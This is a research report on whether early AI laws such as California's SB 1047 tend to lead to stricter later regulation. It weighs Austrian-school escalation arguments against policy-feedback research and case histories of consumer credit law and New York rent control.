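# Do early AI regulations lead to further intervention? Evidence from rent control, finance, technology law and the first AI rules

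## The claim that one intervention leads to another, and how to test it

Governments have only recently begun to pass binding AI laws. The European Union and Colorado adopted theirs in 2024, and California adopted one in 2025 for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Much of the debate over these laws is about what will follow them. Some critics would grant that a modest first law does little harm by itself, but they worry that it creates pressure for more law because those who gain from it will want to extend it, it distorts the market, or it fails in a way that seems to call for repair. Many supporters of early regulation answer that broader rules are coming anyway and that a government that waits will write worse ones.

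The critics' claim is about a century old, and economists first made it about ordinary goods such as milk and housing. In this report, the first rule is the earliest binding rule a government makes on a subject, and a follow-on rule is any later rule on the same subject, whatever its cause. Escalation is a series of follow-on rules, each broader or stricter than the last, caused at least partly by the effects of earlier rules. Causation is hard to establish. If a legislature passes a mild AI law and a strict one three years later, the strict law is a follow-on rule, but it is not escalation if the legislature would have passed it anyway.

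### Mises and the price of milk

Ludwig von Mises (1881–1973), an Austrian economist and critic of socialism, worked out the argument in the 1920s. Decades later, in lectures in Argentina published as *Economic Policy*, he illustrated it with the price of milk. In his example, parents complain that milk has become expensive, and the government sets a maximum price below the market price. More families can now afford milk, so demand rises, but the farmers with the highest costs lose money selling it. They send cows to slaughter or turn their milk into butter and cheese, which have no price cap. With less milk for more customers, queues form, some families go without, and children on the whole drink less than before the cap.

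The officials try rationing, which divides up the smaller supply without increasing it. When they ask the farmers why production has fallen, the farmers reply that their costs, including fodder, are higher than the legal price. So the officials cap the price of fodder, and fodder growers lose money and produce less too. The officials then cap the prices of what the growers buy, and then wages, because labour is a cost at every stage.

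Econlib's *Interference with the Structure of Prices*, a chapter of Mises's treatise *Human Action* (1949), argues that price controls would spread beyond the dairy trade. Capping the costs of milk production would be enough only if everything used to produce milk had no other use. Fields, lorries and farmhands do have other uses. If the government caps the prices of necessities but not luxuries, money and workers move toward luxuries. The government therefore has to cap luxuries too, and eventually every price and wage in the country. Mises called this result socialism and argued that officials could arrive at it without wanting it. His argument does not depend on lobbyists or power-hungry bureaucrats.

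Mises believed that the two world wars had proved him right. Germany and Britain each began with price ceilings on a few foods and went on to control more and more, though in Britain the arrival of American supplies in 1917 cut this process short during the First World War. This is weak evidence because the wars could explain the whole sequence. A country fighting a total war has reasons to commandeer steel and labour whether or not it has capped food prices. Mises also mentioned in passing that a Conservative government in Britain later removed some of the controls.

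Mises allowed two exceptions to the argument. The first is urban land, which earns more from housing than from crops. A rent ceiling that takes only part of the difference gives the landlord no reason to turn the land over to farming, so it does not reduce the supply of housing, though it still raises demand and so creates a shortage. Mises thought that real governments never set rents so carefully, and that even a promise to exempt new buildings would not reassure investors, who would expect the government to break it. The second exception is monopoly. If the competitive price is *p* and the lowest monopoly price is *m*, a ceiling between *p* and *m* can make it profitable for the seller to return to the competitive price, and production then rises.

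None of the AI laws so far fixes a price. They require developers to do such things as assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents. The mechanism in the milk story, in which a price cap causes a shortage, therefore does not directly apply to them. But the general pattern might still apply, in which a rule has frustrating effects that lawmakers did not foresee, and they respond with another rule.

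### Why officials might extend a rule instead of repealing it

The officials in the milk story could lift the cap, and Mises did not fully explain why they would rather add another. Sanford Ikeda, an economist at Purchase College in New York State, has worked on this question since the 1990s. Ikeda (2016), in *The Misesian Paradox*, attributes the choice to ignorance, drawing on two other economists of the Austrian school. He takes the idea of sheer ignorance, in which people do not know that there is anything to find out, from Israel Kirzner. A shortage of fodder looks to officials like a new problem in the fodder trade, because a rule's effects often appear far from the rule itself. Ikeda also uses Friedrich Hayek's idea that free prices carry scattered knowledge about what is scarce and where. Each control distorts some of that information, so officials may understand less after the fifth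 rule than they did after the first.

In Ikeda's view, interest groups make matters worse. A rule usually gives somebody a privilege, and the holders become a constituency, a group that gains from a rule and defends it. *The Dynamics of Disintervention* (2009), his article for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), argues that the sequence ends in a system-wide crisis. The economy matches the plans of buyers and sellers less and less well, until the crisis discredits piecemeal intervention and the country turns either to full planning or to much freer markets.

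Ikeda expects some kinds of rules to lead to further intervention faster than others. He ranks monetary policy as the most disruptive, followed by price controls, regulation that leaves prices alone, and redistribution. Most AI law would fall into the third category. Christopher Coyne, an economist who debated Ikeda in 2016, objected that a small extra step in a licensing process may do far less damage than a heavy tax on new wealth, so the effect depends on the scale of the particular measure. Ikeda agreed that this was a fair point and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had checked the ranking against the facts.

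Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, gave crises the main role in the growth of government. His book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which Hall and Yonk describe as a detailed explanation of how American government grew in the twentieth century, is the source of the "ratchet". In this account, government grows at a steady rate in ordinary times, and its powers jump during a war or depression. They shrink when the crisis passes, but remain above the level they would have reached at the old growth rate. Ordinary growth then resumes from that higher level.

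Higgs cared less about budgets than about the scope of official authority over economic decisions. Hiring more soldiers, for example, makes a government bigger without giving it the new power that it claims by drafting them. He thought that officials in an emergency prefer commands to taxes because a command like conscription hides a cost that would otherwise appear on tax bills. After the emergency, the new agencies and their clients resist closure, and court rulings from the crisis stay in force. Higgs thought this was only part of the explanation, because people who had lived under the emergency powers had also changed their minds about what a government could safely do.

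The ratchet differs from the milk story, which is awkward for anyone who cites both to support the same conclusion. Emergency powers need not fail in order to last, and may last because people find them tolerable. The next crisis then sets off the next expansion. Earlier rules make that expansion easier by leaving behind agencies, precedents and beliefs, an influence political scientists call policy feedback.

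### The objection from deregulation

Since the 1920s, mixed economies have moved back and forth between more and less intervention. If intervention led to more intervention without limit, they should no longer be mixed economies by now. Reason's *Intervention Begets Intervention*, a sympathetic account of Mises and Ikeda, lists the American evidence: environmental legislation under Nixon, the end of trucking and airline rules under Carter, looser banking law under Clinton, and new banking rules after that.

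Kurrild-Klitgaard (2004), in *The political economy of the dynamic nature of government intervention*, looked at thirty years of data and found no steady trend towards more or less intervention. He admires the Austrian school, which gives his doubts that one intervention leads to another some extra weight. His data came from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank whose index of economic freedom scores countries from 0 to 10. The average score fell during the 1970s and early 1980s, meaning that governments were intervening more, then rose and levelled off. In Denmark the public sector and the regulation of business grew, monetary and trade policy became freer, and labour regulation ended up roughly where it had started.

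These averages are strong evidence against Mises's forecast of a choice between capitalism and socialism, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that rules in one field can lead to more rules while those in another field decline. Denmark's business regulation did grow, and finding out why would require following particular rules.

Kurrild-Klitgaard also objected to the logic. Officials whose rule has caused problems can trim it, replace it, or leave it alone and accept the consequences, but Mises wrote as if they had to either repeal it or extend it. His theory explains little about when they will choose each option. Jeremy Shearmur, a philosopher in the 2016 debate, thought they usually accept the consequences. He argued that a government that really followed the course in Mises's milk example would soon retreat to keep the economy working, while most clumsy interventions cause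 limited problems that politicians can live with. His example was rent control.

Ikeda accepts that Mises was wrong to expect only laissez-faire or socialism after each collapse, but argues in his defence that an unstable system can still last for a long time. Ikeda (2004), in *The Dynamics of Interventionism*, defines the process to include periods when government contracts as well as periods when it expands. In FEE's *Mises Was Right* (2016), he separates a country's institutions, which persist, from its set of economic policies, which breaks down in a crisis and later grows back. He argues that deregulation is usually partial. Businesses rush into the deregulated areas, something goes wrong, and the public asks for rules again. He applies this account to recent American finance, where Congress loosened banking law in 1980 and 1999 but left the Federal Reserve and the government-sponsored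 mortgage companies in place, and a crisis followed in 2008.

This defence makes the theory hard to test. If growth, retreat and renewed growth all fit it, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Ikeda himself asks in his essay whether his solution is an "immunizing stratagem", a change to a theory that protects it from any counterexample. Higgs says he agrees with nearly all of Ikeda's reasoning, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about history. He observes that when one interventionist system dies, another replaces it, because voters want neither full socialism nor a fully free market, and because politicians leave entrepreneurs enough room to keep living standards up. He adds that Mises worked out his logic for a country at peace, and so left out the wars that greatly enlarged real governments.

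These exchanges leave only the modest claim that rules sometimes cause further rules. Nobody in the debate estimated how often they do.

### The argument over AI

Mises assumed that officials mean well, whereas Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, bases his version of the argument on political pressure. In his 2024 article *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball uses the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to send safety certifications to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. He assumes that over ten or twenty years AI will threaten the income of well-connected professions such as teaching, medicine and law, and that regulators respond to pressure from such groups or from politicians who feel that pressure themselves.

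Ball then imagines working at the new office. In this scenario, catastrophes are rare, and the staff have little to do beyond paperwork and want to show their worth. Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and teachers' unions demand action. The office has no authority over education, but it does oversee the models the parents are using, so its staff reread the developers' certifications and decide that the safety assurances are inadequate. The office issues a subpoena and perhaps files a lawsuit, and legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers.

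He found one route to expansion in the text of the bill. For a newly trained model, the threshold above which the rules applied included a training cost of at least $100 million. For a model adapted from one already covered, the threshold was only an amount of computing power, which the office could change at its discretion.

The detail about thresholds is a valid point about drafting. The rest is conjecture, as Ball makes plain, and will remain so because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. It is also open to the objection that if teachers' unions are strong enough to bend a safety office to their purposes, they may be strong enough to get a law against AI teaching without one. A reader made a similar objection below the article, writing that after a scandal, politicians with no agency to turn to would call for new legislation, and that a law passed in a panic would be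 broader and worse. The reader suggested that minimal rules now might prevent this. Ball has since also argued that early rules lock in mistakes, which is a claim about how long rules last and could be true even if they never grow.

Mises Wire's *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture* makes a more sweeping claim, saying, "Intervention begets more intervention." Its publisher, the Mises Institute, is an American organisation that promotes Austrian economics and notes that articles on its website do not necessarily express its views. The commentary concerns the June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from the newest models of the AI company Anthropic. It accuses the leading AI companies of advertising their products' dangers and asking for licences and tests in the hope of shutting out competitors, and says the government then turned on them. The commentary does not describe one rule leading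 to another, because by its account most of what came before the order was lobbying and marketing. The main earlier government act, the Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, grew out of a contract dispute.

People who favour early rules argue that delay can also lead to bad regulation. Anthropic warned in 2024 that delay would bring hasty and poorly designed rules, and in 2026 it extended its case for acting early with a proposal on testing. Anthropic is not neutral, because as a developer it would be subject to such rules and might also profit from them. Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, argued in 2025 that delay lets the industry gain the power to shape the rules it will eventually face. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of academics and policy experts wrote for Newsom in 2025, stresses that the opportunity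 to set policy comes early and may not last.

Ball and the California group both think that early choices last, but they draw opposite lessons from this. Ball's dispute with Anthropic depends instead on what a legislature would do if it had no first rule to build on. Ball's fear is serious only if the legislature would mostly leave AI alone, while Anthropic's matters only if it would legislate anyway and do so badly.

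### Separating causes from coincidences

AI law is too young to settle that quarrel. Rent control, banking and privacy have longer histories, and three questions help to show whether a first rule in any of these fields caused the later ones:

1. Did lawmakers cite the effects of the first rule when they made the next one?
2. Did groups that the first rule created or strengthened push for the next one?
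3. Did comparable places without the first rule act anyway?

Lawmakers give their reasons in speeches, committee reports and the preambles of statutes, which need careful reading to tell whether they cite the original problem or an effect of the earlier rule. After a price cap on milk, for example, a minister might complain that milk is still expensive, which is the original problem, or that farmers have switched to butter, which is an effect of the cap. Switching to butter is a workaround, a legal change in behaviour or product that avoids a rule and defeats its purpose. A law that closes a workaround is probably one of the clearest cases of one rule causing another.

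A pressure group counts as evidence for the claim only if it owes its existence or its strength to the first rule. The teachers' unions in Ball's story would not meet this condition, since they were powerful long before anyone proposed a Frontier Model Division. The division's own staff would, and so would a firm that made its living preparing safety certifications. The group must also have asked for the next rule, and there should be some sign that legislators listened.

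Comparisons between places are harder to arrange. If five countries adopt the same strict rule within a few years, and only two of them had a milder rule before, the milder rule was probably not necessary for the strict one. This reasoning fails where governments copy one another, because a country without a milder rule may be reacting to its neighbour's.

Three rival explanations can account for a series of increasingly strict rules even if the first did not cause the later ones. The first is continuing harm. If a rule is too weak to fix the original problem, legislators try again. The weak rule has not caused its successor in the way that the milk cap caused the fodder cap, because the harm would have existed without it. The second is new technology, which creates problems that the first rule never covered. The third is a shared shift in opinion, as when a war or a scandal leaves voters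 in many countries wanting more regulation at about the same time. The change in beliefs that Higgs describes after a crisis is close to this, although he thought that experience of the emergency rules themselves helped cause it. All three explanations are strong for AI, since the models change within months and the same alarming news reaches every legislature at once.

Repeals need the same test as expansions, because a survey of escalations alone would always seem to support Mises. A rule can cause its own decline by provoking the people it burdens to get it cut back, or it can lapse because the problem it addressed went away. When the answers to the three questions conflict, the comparison with other places deserves the most weight, because lawmakers and lobbyists both have reasons to misstate why they acted.

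## What research has found about how laws change later politics

The Austrian economists argued mostly from logic. Since the 1980s, political scientists have gathered evidence on policy feedback, the influence of existing laws on later politics. Positive feedback strengthens support for keeping or extending a policy. Negative feedback weakens the policy, for example by provoking the people who bear its costs. (Some scholars, borrowing from systems theory, use the two terms almost the other way round.)

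Most of this research is about whether laws last, but a law can become nearly impossible to repeal without ever being expanded. Evidence that laws last is fairly easy to find, but there is less evidence that they expand because of their own effects.

### Who gains from a policy, and what people learn from it

In 1935 the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote, in a book on tariffs, that "new policies create a new politics". The Hill's *Policy creates politics* recounts his reasoning that a tariff lets industries grow that could not exist without it, and these industries become the "fighting legions" behind it. Industries that the tariff hurts must adapt or die. So the tariff has richer supporters and fewer opponents when Congress next debates it, even if nobody has changed their mind.

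*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Paul Pierson, 1993) described two ways a policy can change later politics. One is through the resources and incentives it provides. In one of Pierson's examples, Congress made pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War more generous, and the veterans then organised to demand still better ones. The historical sociologist Theda Skocpol, whose work Pierson was reviewing, found that their main organisation gained members as the pensions grew and set up a committee in Washington to lobby for more. In Sweden, the government let trade unions run the unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union.

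The other way a policy affects later politics is through what people learn from it. Claimants whom a benefit office treats with suspicion may learn that the government does not listen to people like them. People can also learn from a policy whom to blame. Pierson thought that voters rarely give a government credit or blame for an outcome unless they can see the outcome, trace it to a policy and trace the policy to a politician. He suspected that these effects on ordinary citizens might be the most important political result of the growth of government, and complained that his colleagues had mostly studied officials and interest groups.

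Most examples in this literature are benefit programmes, but Pierson cites one about regulation from David Vogel's history of American business. The regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied across many industries at once, whereas older ones had usually dealt with a single trade. As a result, executives who had seen themselves as steelmakers or grocers recognised their common interests and became a powerful group that wanted fewer rules. They founded or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce.

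Pierson wrote that there were many persuasive examples of laws changing later politics, but he acknowledged that nobody knew how common such effects were or when to expect them.

### Why policies become harder to reverse

Pierson also borrowed an idea from economists who study technology. The QWERTY keyboard remained the standard after better layouts appeared, because typists had learned it and manufacturers had built for it. The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that produce this kind of lock-in:

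- Set-up costs are large, so people who have paid them want to go on using what they bought.
- Users get better at the thing with practice.
- Each user gains when others make the same choice, as drivers do when everyone keeps to the same side of the road.
- People expect one option to win and adopt it early, which helps it to win.

Under these conditions an option yields increasing returns, meaning its advantage over the alternatives grows the longer people use it. Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that such processes are common in politics.

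Pierson's best example is Social Security, the American public pension. Since 1939 it has paid pensioners out of current workers' contributions. If a government replaced it with private savings accounts, current workers would have to pay twice, once for their parents' pensions and once for their own. Pierson used this "double-payment problem" to explain why Ronald Reagan could not privatise the system while Margaret Thatcher moved Britain a long way towards private pensions. Labour and Conservative governments had alternated in power in the 1960s and 1970s, so Britain had no mature earnings-related scheme and switching cost much less.

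The comparison is a good one because the two leaders wanted similar things, but it covers only two countries, and a British prime minister with a majority faces far fewer obstacles than an American president. The argument also explains only why a policy stays in place, not why it expands. A pension system can remain unprivatised for fifty years without adding any new benefits. By the same reasoning, a company that has spent heavily on complying with one AI law would have grounds to oppose both its repeal and a stricter law that made the investment worthless.

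### Pensions, health insurance and voting

Older Americans were once among the country's poorest and least politically powerful people, according to Harvard Magazine. They now vote and write to politicians more than other age groups do. The political scientist Andrea Campbell attributes much of this change to Social Security, which gave older people income, free time in retirement and a reason to follow politics. It also gave parties and lobby groups an obvious set of people to mobilise.

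The effect of Social Security is hard to separate from other changes in those decades, such as better health and more schooling. Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, did this by comparing pensioners with different incomes. Richer people normally take more part in politics, but when the subject is Social Security, poorer pensioners, who depend on the programme more, are more active. This reversal is clearest for writing letters about the programme, but it also appears in voting and campaign contributions. Better health or schooling would not easily produce it, since richer people tend to be healthier and better educated.

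The result is less informative about how programmes grow, because the best-known surges of letters came in the 1980s and 1990s, when politicians proposed cuts and pensioners helped to defeat them. The evidence on expansion comes from the 1950s, when Congress repeatedly extended Social Security to new occupations and raised its payments. Historians long credited this expansion to officials inside the Social Security bureaucracy. *Bringing the Constituents Back In*, a study of letters in congressional records, argues that ordinary Americans who felt entitled to make claims on the government played a larger part, and that the amendments both came from such groups and helped to create them. On either account, the people pressing for more owed their position to the original Act of 1935. This is probably the clearest case in the literature of a law leading to its own expansion.

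Old-age assistance, another programme from the same Act, had a different result. It paid benefits to the elderly poor, and *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* finds that it brought elderly Republican recipients to the polls. As a result, Franklin Roosevelt lost votes in Republican-leaning counties, even though he had given these recipients the money.

More recent studies can better rule out rival explanations, because health insurance for poor Americans has twice reached some people and not others in ways that let researchers compare the two groups. The first time was in 2008, when Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Since chance decided who won, differences between winners and losers must come from the insurance or from the lottery itself. The economists Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that Medicaid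 raised turnout in that year's presidential election by about 7 percent, with larger effects among men (18 percent) and in Democratic counties (10 percent). These increases are relative, so a 7 percent rise would take turnout from 30 percent to about 32 percent. They found no increase in later elections up to 2010.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, Barack Obama's health reform, expanded Medicaid only in states that agreed to it. Joshua Clinton and Michael Sances compared places in states that expanded Medicaid with places in states that did not, and found a modest rise in voter turnout that soon faded. Jake Haselswerdt also found a rise, but part of it seemed to come from Republicans who opposed the law. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues studied all the Act's insurance provisions together and found an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

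Opinion moved a little more. Sances and Clinton found higher approval of the Act in states that had expanded Medicaid, but only after the 2016 election, when a Republican president and Congress made repeal a real possibility. As with the pensioners' letters, people rallied when they stood to lose something. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler conclude from their work on the Act that feedback does not occur everywhere and that other forces can offset it. Party loyalty is probably one of those forces. Jacob Hacker and Pierson, who edited AAPSS (2019), a journal issue on designing policies with feedback in mind, think that polarisation and inequality have made it much harder for new programmes to win broad acceptance.

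Campbell has also described a case in which an early measure reduced the pressure for a larger one. Medicare and Medicaid, which Congress created in 1965, covered the old and many of the poor, the people whom private insurers were least able to serve. That removed much of the pressure for universal insurance. Campbell calls such measures "half solutions". If a first AI law worked this way, it would make further regulation less likely, which would reassure critics who fear escalation and worry supporters who see the law as a first step.

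### Disclosure rules and the borrowers who did not mobilise

The first AI laws do not pay benefits such as pensions, so evidence from regulation should count for more than evidence from benefit programs. Mallory SoRelle, a political scientist at Duke University, has studied how American consumer credit rules affect the people they are meant to protect. Many of these rules require disclosure. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, for example, required lenders to state the cost of a loan in a standard form so that borrowers could compare offers. *The Long History of Truth in Lending* notes that disclosure once accompanied legal caps on interest and only later replaced them.

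SoRelle attributes the preference for disclosure to Americans' reliance on borrowing for things that other rich countries provide through wages or public services. Because of this reliance, lawmakers avoid any protection that might lead banks to lend less. Disclosure lets them protect borrowers without banning any lending practice.

In the Democracy Paradox interview *Mallory SoRelle on the Politics of Consumer Credit* (2021), SoRelle describes two lessons that borrowers draw from rules requiring lenders to disclose loan terms. The first is that a bad loan is a result of their own poor choice or the bank's lack of clarity, because the form leaves the decision to the person who signs it. The second is that the loan is a matter between them and the bank, because nothing on the form shows that the government required it. Shoppers see the Department of Agriculture's mark on meat and know that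 the government has inspected it, but a credit card agreement looks like the bank's own paperwork. Borrowers with a complaint therefore call the bank and do not think to write to Congress.

In *Privatizing Financial Protection*, SoRelle (2022) concluded from a survey of 1,500 borrowers and two survey experiments that people's experience of credit regulation makes them less politically active, even on behalf of reforms they support. About 70 percent of the people she surveyed supported a proposal to limit overdraft fees, the charges of about $34 that banks make when a purchase takes an account below zero. The proposal would have required cash machines to warn customers, limited banks to one fee per monthly statement, and tied the fee to the bank's costs.

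*Privatizing Financial Protection* reports in its appendix that each extra point of blame survey respondents placed on the government went with a 0.28-point rise in their willingness to take political action (standard error 0.03). Blaming banks and borrowers had no detectable effect on that willingness (−0.02, standard error 0.04), though it went with more willingness to complain to the bank. The link between blaming the government and political action is therefore fairly strong, but the link between using credit and blaming the market is weaker. People who used a credit card or another loan leaned towards blaming the market by only about 0.15 points more than people who did not, and the statistical models explained only about 7 percent of the variation in blame. Americans who distrust government solutions may have blamed themselves and their banks even without the disclosure forms.

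*Disclosure's great, but what consumers really need is protection*, American Banker's review of SoRelle's book, raises the different objection that she dismisses the influence of banks and their lobbyists too easily. If lenders can block stricter rules by themselves, it hardly matters whether borrowers mobilise.

The fate of a later overdraft rule fits both explanations. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress had created after the financial crisis, issued a rule that would have limited most overdraft fees to $5. NCLC's *The 12 Billion Overdraft Trap* (2026) estimates that the rule would have saved households $5 billion a year, or an average of $225 for each household that pays the fees. Congress overturned it in 2025. Consumer Reports (2025) had collected 28,708 signatures supporting the rule, one for every 800 of the 23 million households that, by its own count,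 regularly pay overdraft fees. Few of the people who stood to gain seem to have campaigned for the rule, although a single organisation's petition is a poor measure of public feeling and a Republican Congress would probably have overturned the rule anyway.

Credit law nevertheless grew. SoRelle's appendix lists 21 federal laws between 1968 and 2010. Of these, 86 percent required disclosure and 57 percent restricted what lenders could do, and many did both. The laws did not become steadily stricter. Restrictions appeared in six of the nine laws up to 1978, none of the four between 1980 and 1991, and six of the eight from 1996 onwards. Further rules were evidently possible without a popular movement, though the list cannot show how many responded to earlier rules and how many to new products or the 2008 crash.

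Officials may have provided some of the momentum that borrowers did not. When Congress was preparing the Truth in Lending Act, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve Board said that the Fed did not want to administer the law because it had no experience protecting consumers. SoRelle says that after several decades in charge, the agencies that had been reluctant to take on consumer protection wanted to keep it. The newer bureau has given the public more reason to support it. *What Dismantling Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Will Cost Americans*, from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, reports that the bureau has passed on more than 6.8 million complaints to companies. The second Trump administration still planned massive cuts to the bureau, though a federal judge at first blocked its plan.

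How far this applies to AI depends on who is meant to read the disclosure. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine, or that a chatbot can make mistakes, resembles a credit form. It reaches people at the moment of use, leaves the decision to them and usually doesn't mention that a law requires it. Someone who then follows bad advice may well blame themselves or the company, so such a law would probably not create a popular movement for stricter ones. Few users will read published safety plans and incident reports, such as those California requires from frontier developers, but researchers, journalists and campaigners will. These readers already see AI as a matter for government, and their response cannot be predicted from SoRelle's survey of borrowers.

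Disclosure rules can also change who profits. Li (2025), in *Back to Banks*, studied a California law that required non-bank lenders to state the yearly cost of small business loans in a standard form, and found that banks gained a larger share of lending. If an AI disclosure rule similarly moved customers towards some companies, those companies would have a reason to defend it.

### Policies that lose support

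Early work on policy feedback focused on programmes that nobody could remove. The political scientist Kent Weaver helped to correct this emphasis by showing, in work on public pensions in rich democracies (2010), that programmes can also undermine themselves. A scheme that pays today's pensioners from today's wages becomes steadily more expensive as the population ages, until the government has to act. The government's options then depend heavily on the scheme it already has, for the same reasons that stopped Reagan.

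Alan Jacobs (not the Jacobs who worked with Mettler) and Weaver generalised the point in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015). A policy can lose support when an organised group accepts it for an early gain and later discovers the losses it brings. Once losses become visible, politicians can also use voters' dislike of them against the policy. Dissatisfaction also leads people to look for alternatives, so options that once looked impossible become respectable. The same policy may gain support in some ways and lose it in others, and the outcome depends on the balance between them.

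European support for biofuels shows such a balance shifting. Grace Skogstad (2017) found that farmers, fuel producers and environmental groups all backed it at first. Some of them turned against it as evidence grew that the crops took land from other uses and pushed up food prices. The European Union cut its support but did not abolish it. Leah Stokes (2020) studied state laws promoting clean energy in the United States. Electric utilities and fossil fuel companies at first underestimated what these new and complicated laws would cost. Once the companies understood, they fought to reverse the laws and succeeded in several states. AI companies could learn in the same way, since nobody yet has much experience of what the new AI laws will cost.

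Negative feedback moves a government away from its current policy, which can lead to deregulation or, as in Mises's milk example, to stricter rules. Jacobs and Weaver's theory is therefore more useful for predicting when a policy is likely to change than for predicting whether it will become stricter or looser.

Public opinion may help set that direction. Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that in the United States, Britain and Canada, the public tends to want less spending when governments spend more, and more when they spend less. This effect, which resembles a thermostat, is stronger on issues that voters care about. It is uncertain whether it extends to regulation, but if it does, a strict first law would reduce public demand for a second. John Coffee describes a similar cycle in financial reform, in which rules tighten after a crash and loosen as memories fade.

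In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik compared several American laws that had served a broad public at the expense of organised interests, asking why some reforms last after the attention that produced them has gone. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but it left the tax committees and lobbyists in place, and Congress put many breaks back over the following years. Airline deregulation in 1978 fared better. Airlines reorganised their routes, new companies entered, some old ones failed, and Congress closed the agency that had set fares. After a few years, hardly anyone was left who could have run the old system or would have profited from it.

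On Patashnik's account, deregulation can entrench itself just as regulation can. This depends on whether a reform breaks up the old interests and whether people invest in the new arrangement. For a first AI law, the evidence would include whether auditing firms have opened and whether companies have hired staff and built systems around its requirements. If not much of this has happened, the law has created little that anyone would defend.

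### How often laws change

Social Security and the 1986 tax reform are famous because something dramatic happened to them. Studying such cases shows how feedback can work, but not how often it does. Event-history studies try to estimate how often laws change by following a large set of them from enactment. For each year they estimate a hazard, the chance that a law will change in that year if it has not changed before. If the hazard is *h* every year, the share of laws that have changed after *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*, so even a hazard of 3 percent would mean that about 46 percent of laws had changed after twenty years.

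Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked every federal domestic programme that the United States established between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress regularly resized programmes and ended some, contrary to the common belief that government programmes last for ever. It was more likely to do so when its party make-up differed from that of the Congress that created them. A programme that begins just before its supporters lose power is especially vulnerable, because its beneficiaries have had little time to organise or come to depend on it.

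Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan (2008) found that the circumstances of a major federal law's passage, including whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, helped predict how soon Congress would amend it. Jordan Ragusa (2010) applied the same method to repeals of landmark laws. Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead later studied repeals going back to 1877 and found that repeals are rare and happen mostly when a united party takes over Congress after a long time in the minority.

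These studies make it hard to believe that laws only ever grow, but they do not measure the share of first rules that lead to broader ones, which is the figure the argument over AI needs. An amendment counts as a change whether it doubles a law's reach or halves it. The programmes that Berry and his co-authors studied are also mostly spending programmes, which Congress can cut in any budget, while a regulation stays in force until somebody acts to remove it.

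People who believe that regulation grows steadily often point to the volume of regulatory text. The Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the American federal rules in force, grew from about 20,000 pages around 1960 to more than 180,000. RegData, a project that began at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, has counted more than a million uses of words and phrases such as "shall", "must" and "may not" in the code. Such counts show that federal agencies as a whole add more text than they remove, and they can show which agencies add the most.

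Page and word counts are a poor guide to how strict rules are. A total ban can take one sentence, whereas a generous list of exemptions may take fifty pages. Page counts of the Federal Register, where agencies publish their proposals and decisions, are even more misleading, because an agency that abolishes a rule has to publish its reasons there, which adds pages. The counts also do not show why an agency wrote a rule. Two hundred new pages on aircraft might close a loophole in an earlier rule, or they might deal with drones, which did not exist when the agency wrote the earlier rule.

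## New York rent regulation: an emergency measure that became permanent

New York City's rent laws are mixed evidence for the claim that one intervention leads to another. The city has regulated rents since 1943, with a gap of only four days, and what began as a wartime measure now covers about a million apartments. But the city's first rent laws, which date from 1920, ended within a decade, and lawmakers have loosened the later ones about as often as they have tightened them.

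### The laws of 1920 and why they ended

The First World War diverted resources from housing. New York built 1,365 tenements in 1915 and only 89 in 1919, according to a history by the Rent Guidelines Board (2020), the city body that now sets the maximum increases in most regulated rents. Landlords brought more than 96,000 eviction cases in 1919, and tenants organised rent strikes. Mayor John Hylan told state legislators that the speculating landlord was one of the greatest causes of socialism. The Assembly expelled its Socialist members, who had been the strongest supporters of rent protection, and passed the rent laws a few hours later.

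Under these laws a tenant could challenge an increase, and the landlord then had to justify it in court. Buildings finished after September 1920 were exempt, and the city freed new housing from property tax until 1932. Builders completed a record 107,185 homes in 1927, and by 1928 the vacancy rate was close to 8 percent. The state had already begun to lift its rent limits on the most expensive apartments, and it let the rest expire in June 1929.

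The tenants who had won these laws could not keep them once apartments were plentiful. During the Depression, many tenants could not pay their rent and rent strikes spread again, but rent control did not return because rents had already fallen and landlords had vacancies to fill.

### From a wartime freeze to a lasting system

Congress authorised price controls in 1942 to hold down wartime inflation. Federal officials at first refused to freeze New York's rents because the city had too many empty apartments, and the Real Estate Board of New York sent telegrams opposing a cap, as The Real Deal's *This month in real estate history* (2014) recounts. The officials changed their minds after a riot in Harlem in August 1943 and threats of rent strikes. On 1 November they froze every rent in the city at its March 1943 level.

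The federal controls nearly expired several times. When they lapsed for a few weeks in 1946, New York State's new rent commissioner kept controls in force there by extending them less than three hours before the federal ones ended. The state set up its own system in 1951 and handed it to the city in 1962, partly because of anger at how the system worked. In 1961 the state had changed a formula so that many more landlords could claim rent increases on grounds of hardship. Tenants objected, and both parties' candidates for mayor promised to demand local control.

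Buildings finished after January 1947 had been exempt from the start. By 1968 the vacancy rate was 1.23 percent and rents in the exempt buildings were rising, so in 1969 the city passed the Rent Stabilization Law. It covered about 325,000 of the newer apartments and another 75,000 that had left the older system. Stabilization is milder than the wartime controls, because the Rent Guidelines Board can raise the limit every year to reflect landlords' costs.

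The older controls may have helped bring about this law. When tenants hold on to cheap apartments, newcomers have to compete for the rest, which pushes up rents in the exempt buildings. But with barely one apartment in eighty available, rents would probably have risen anyway.

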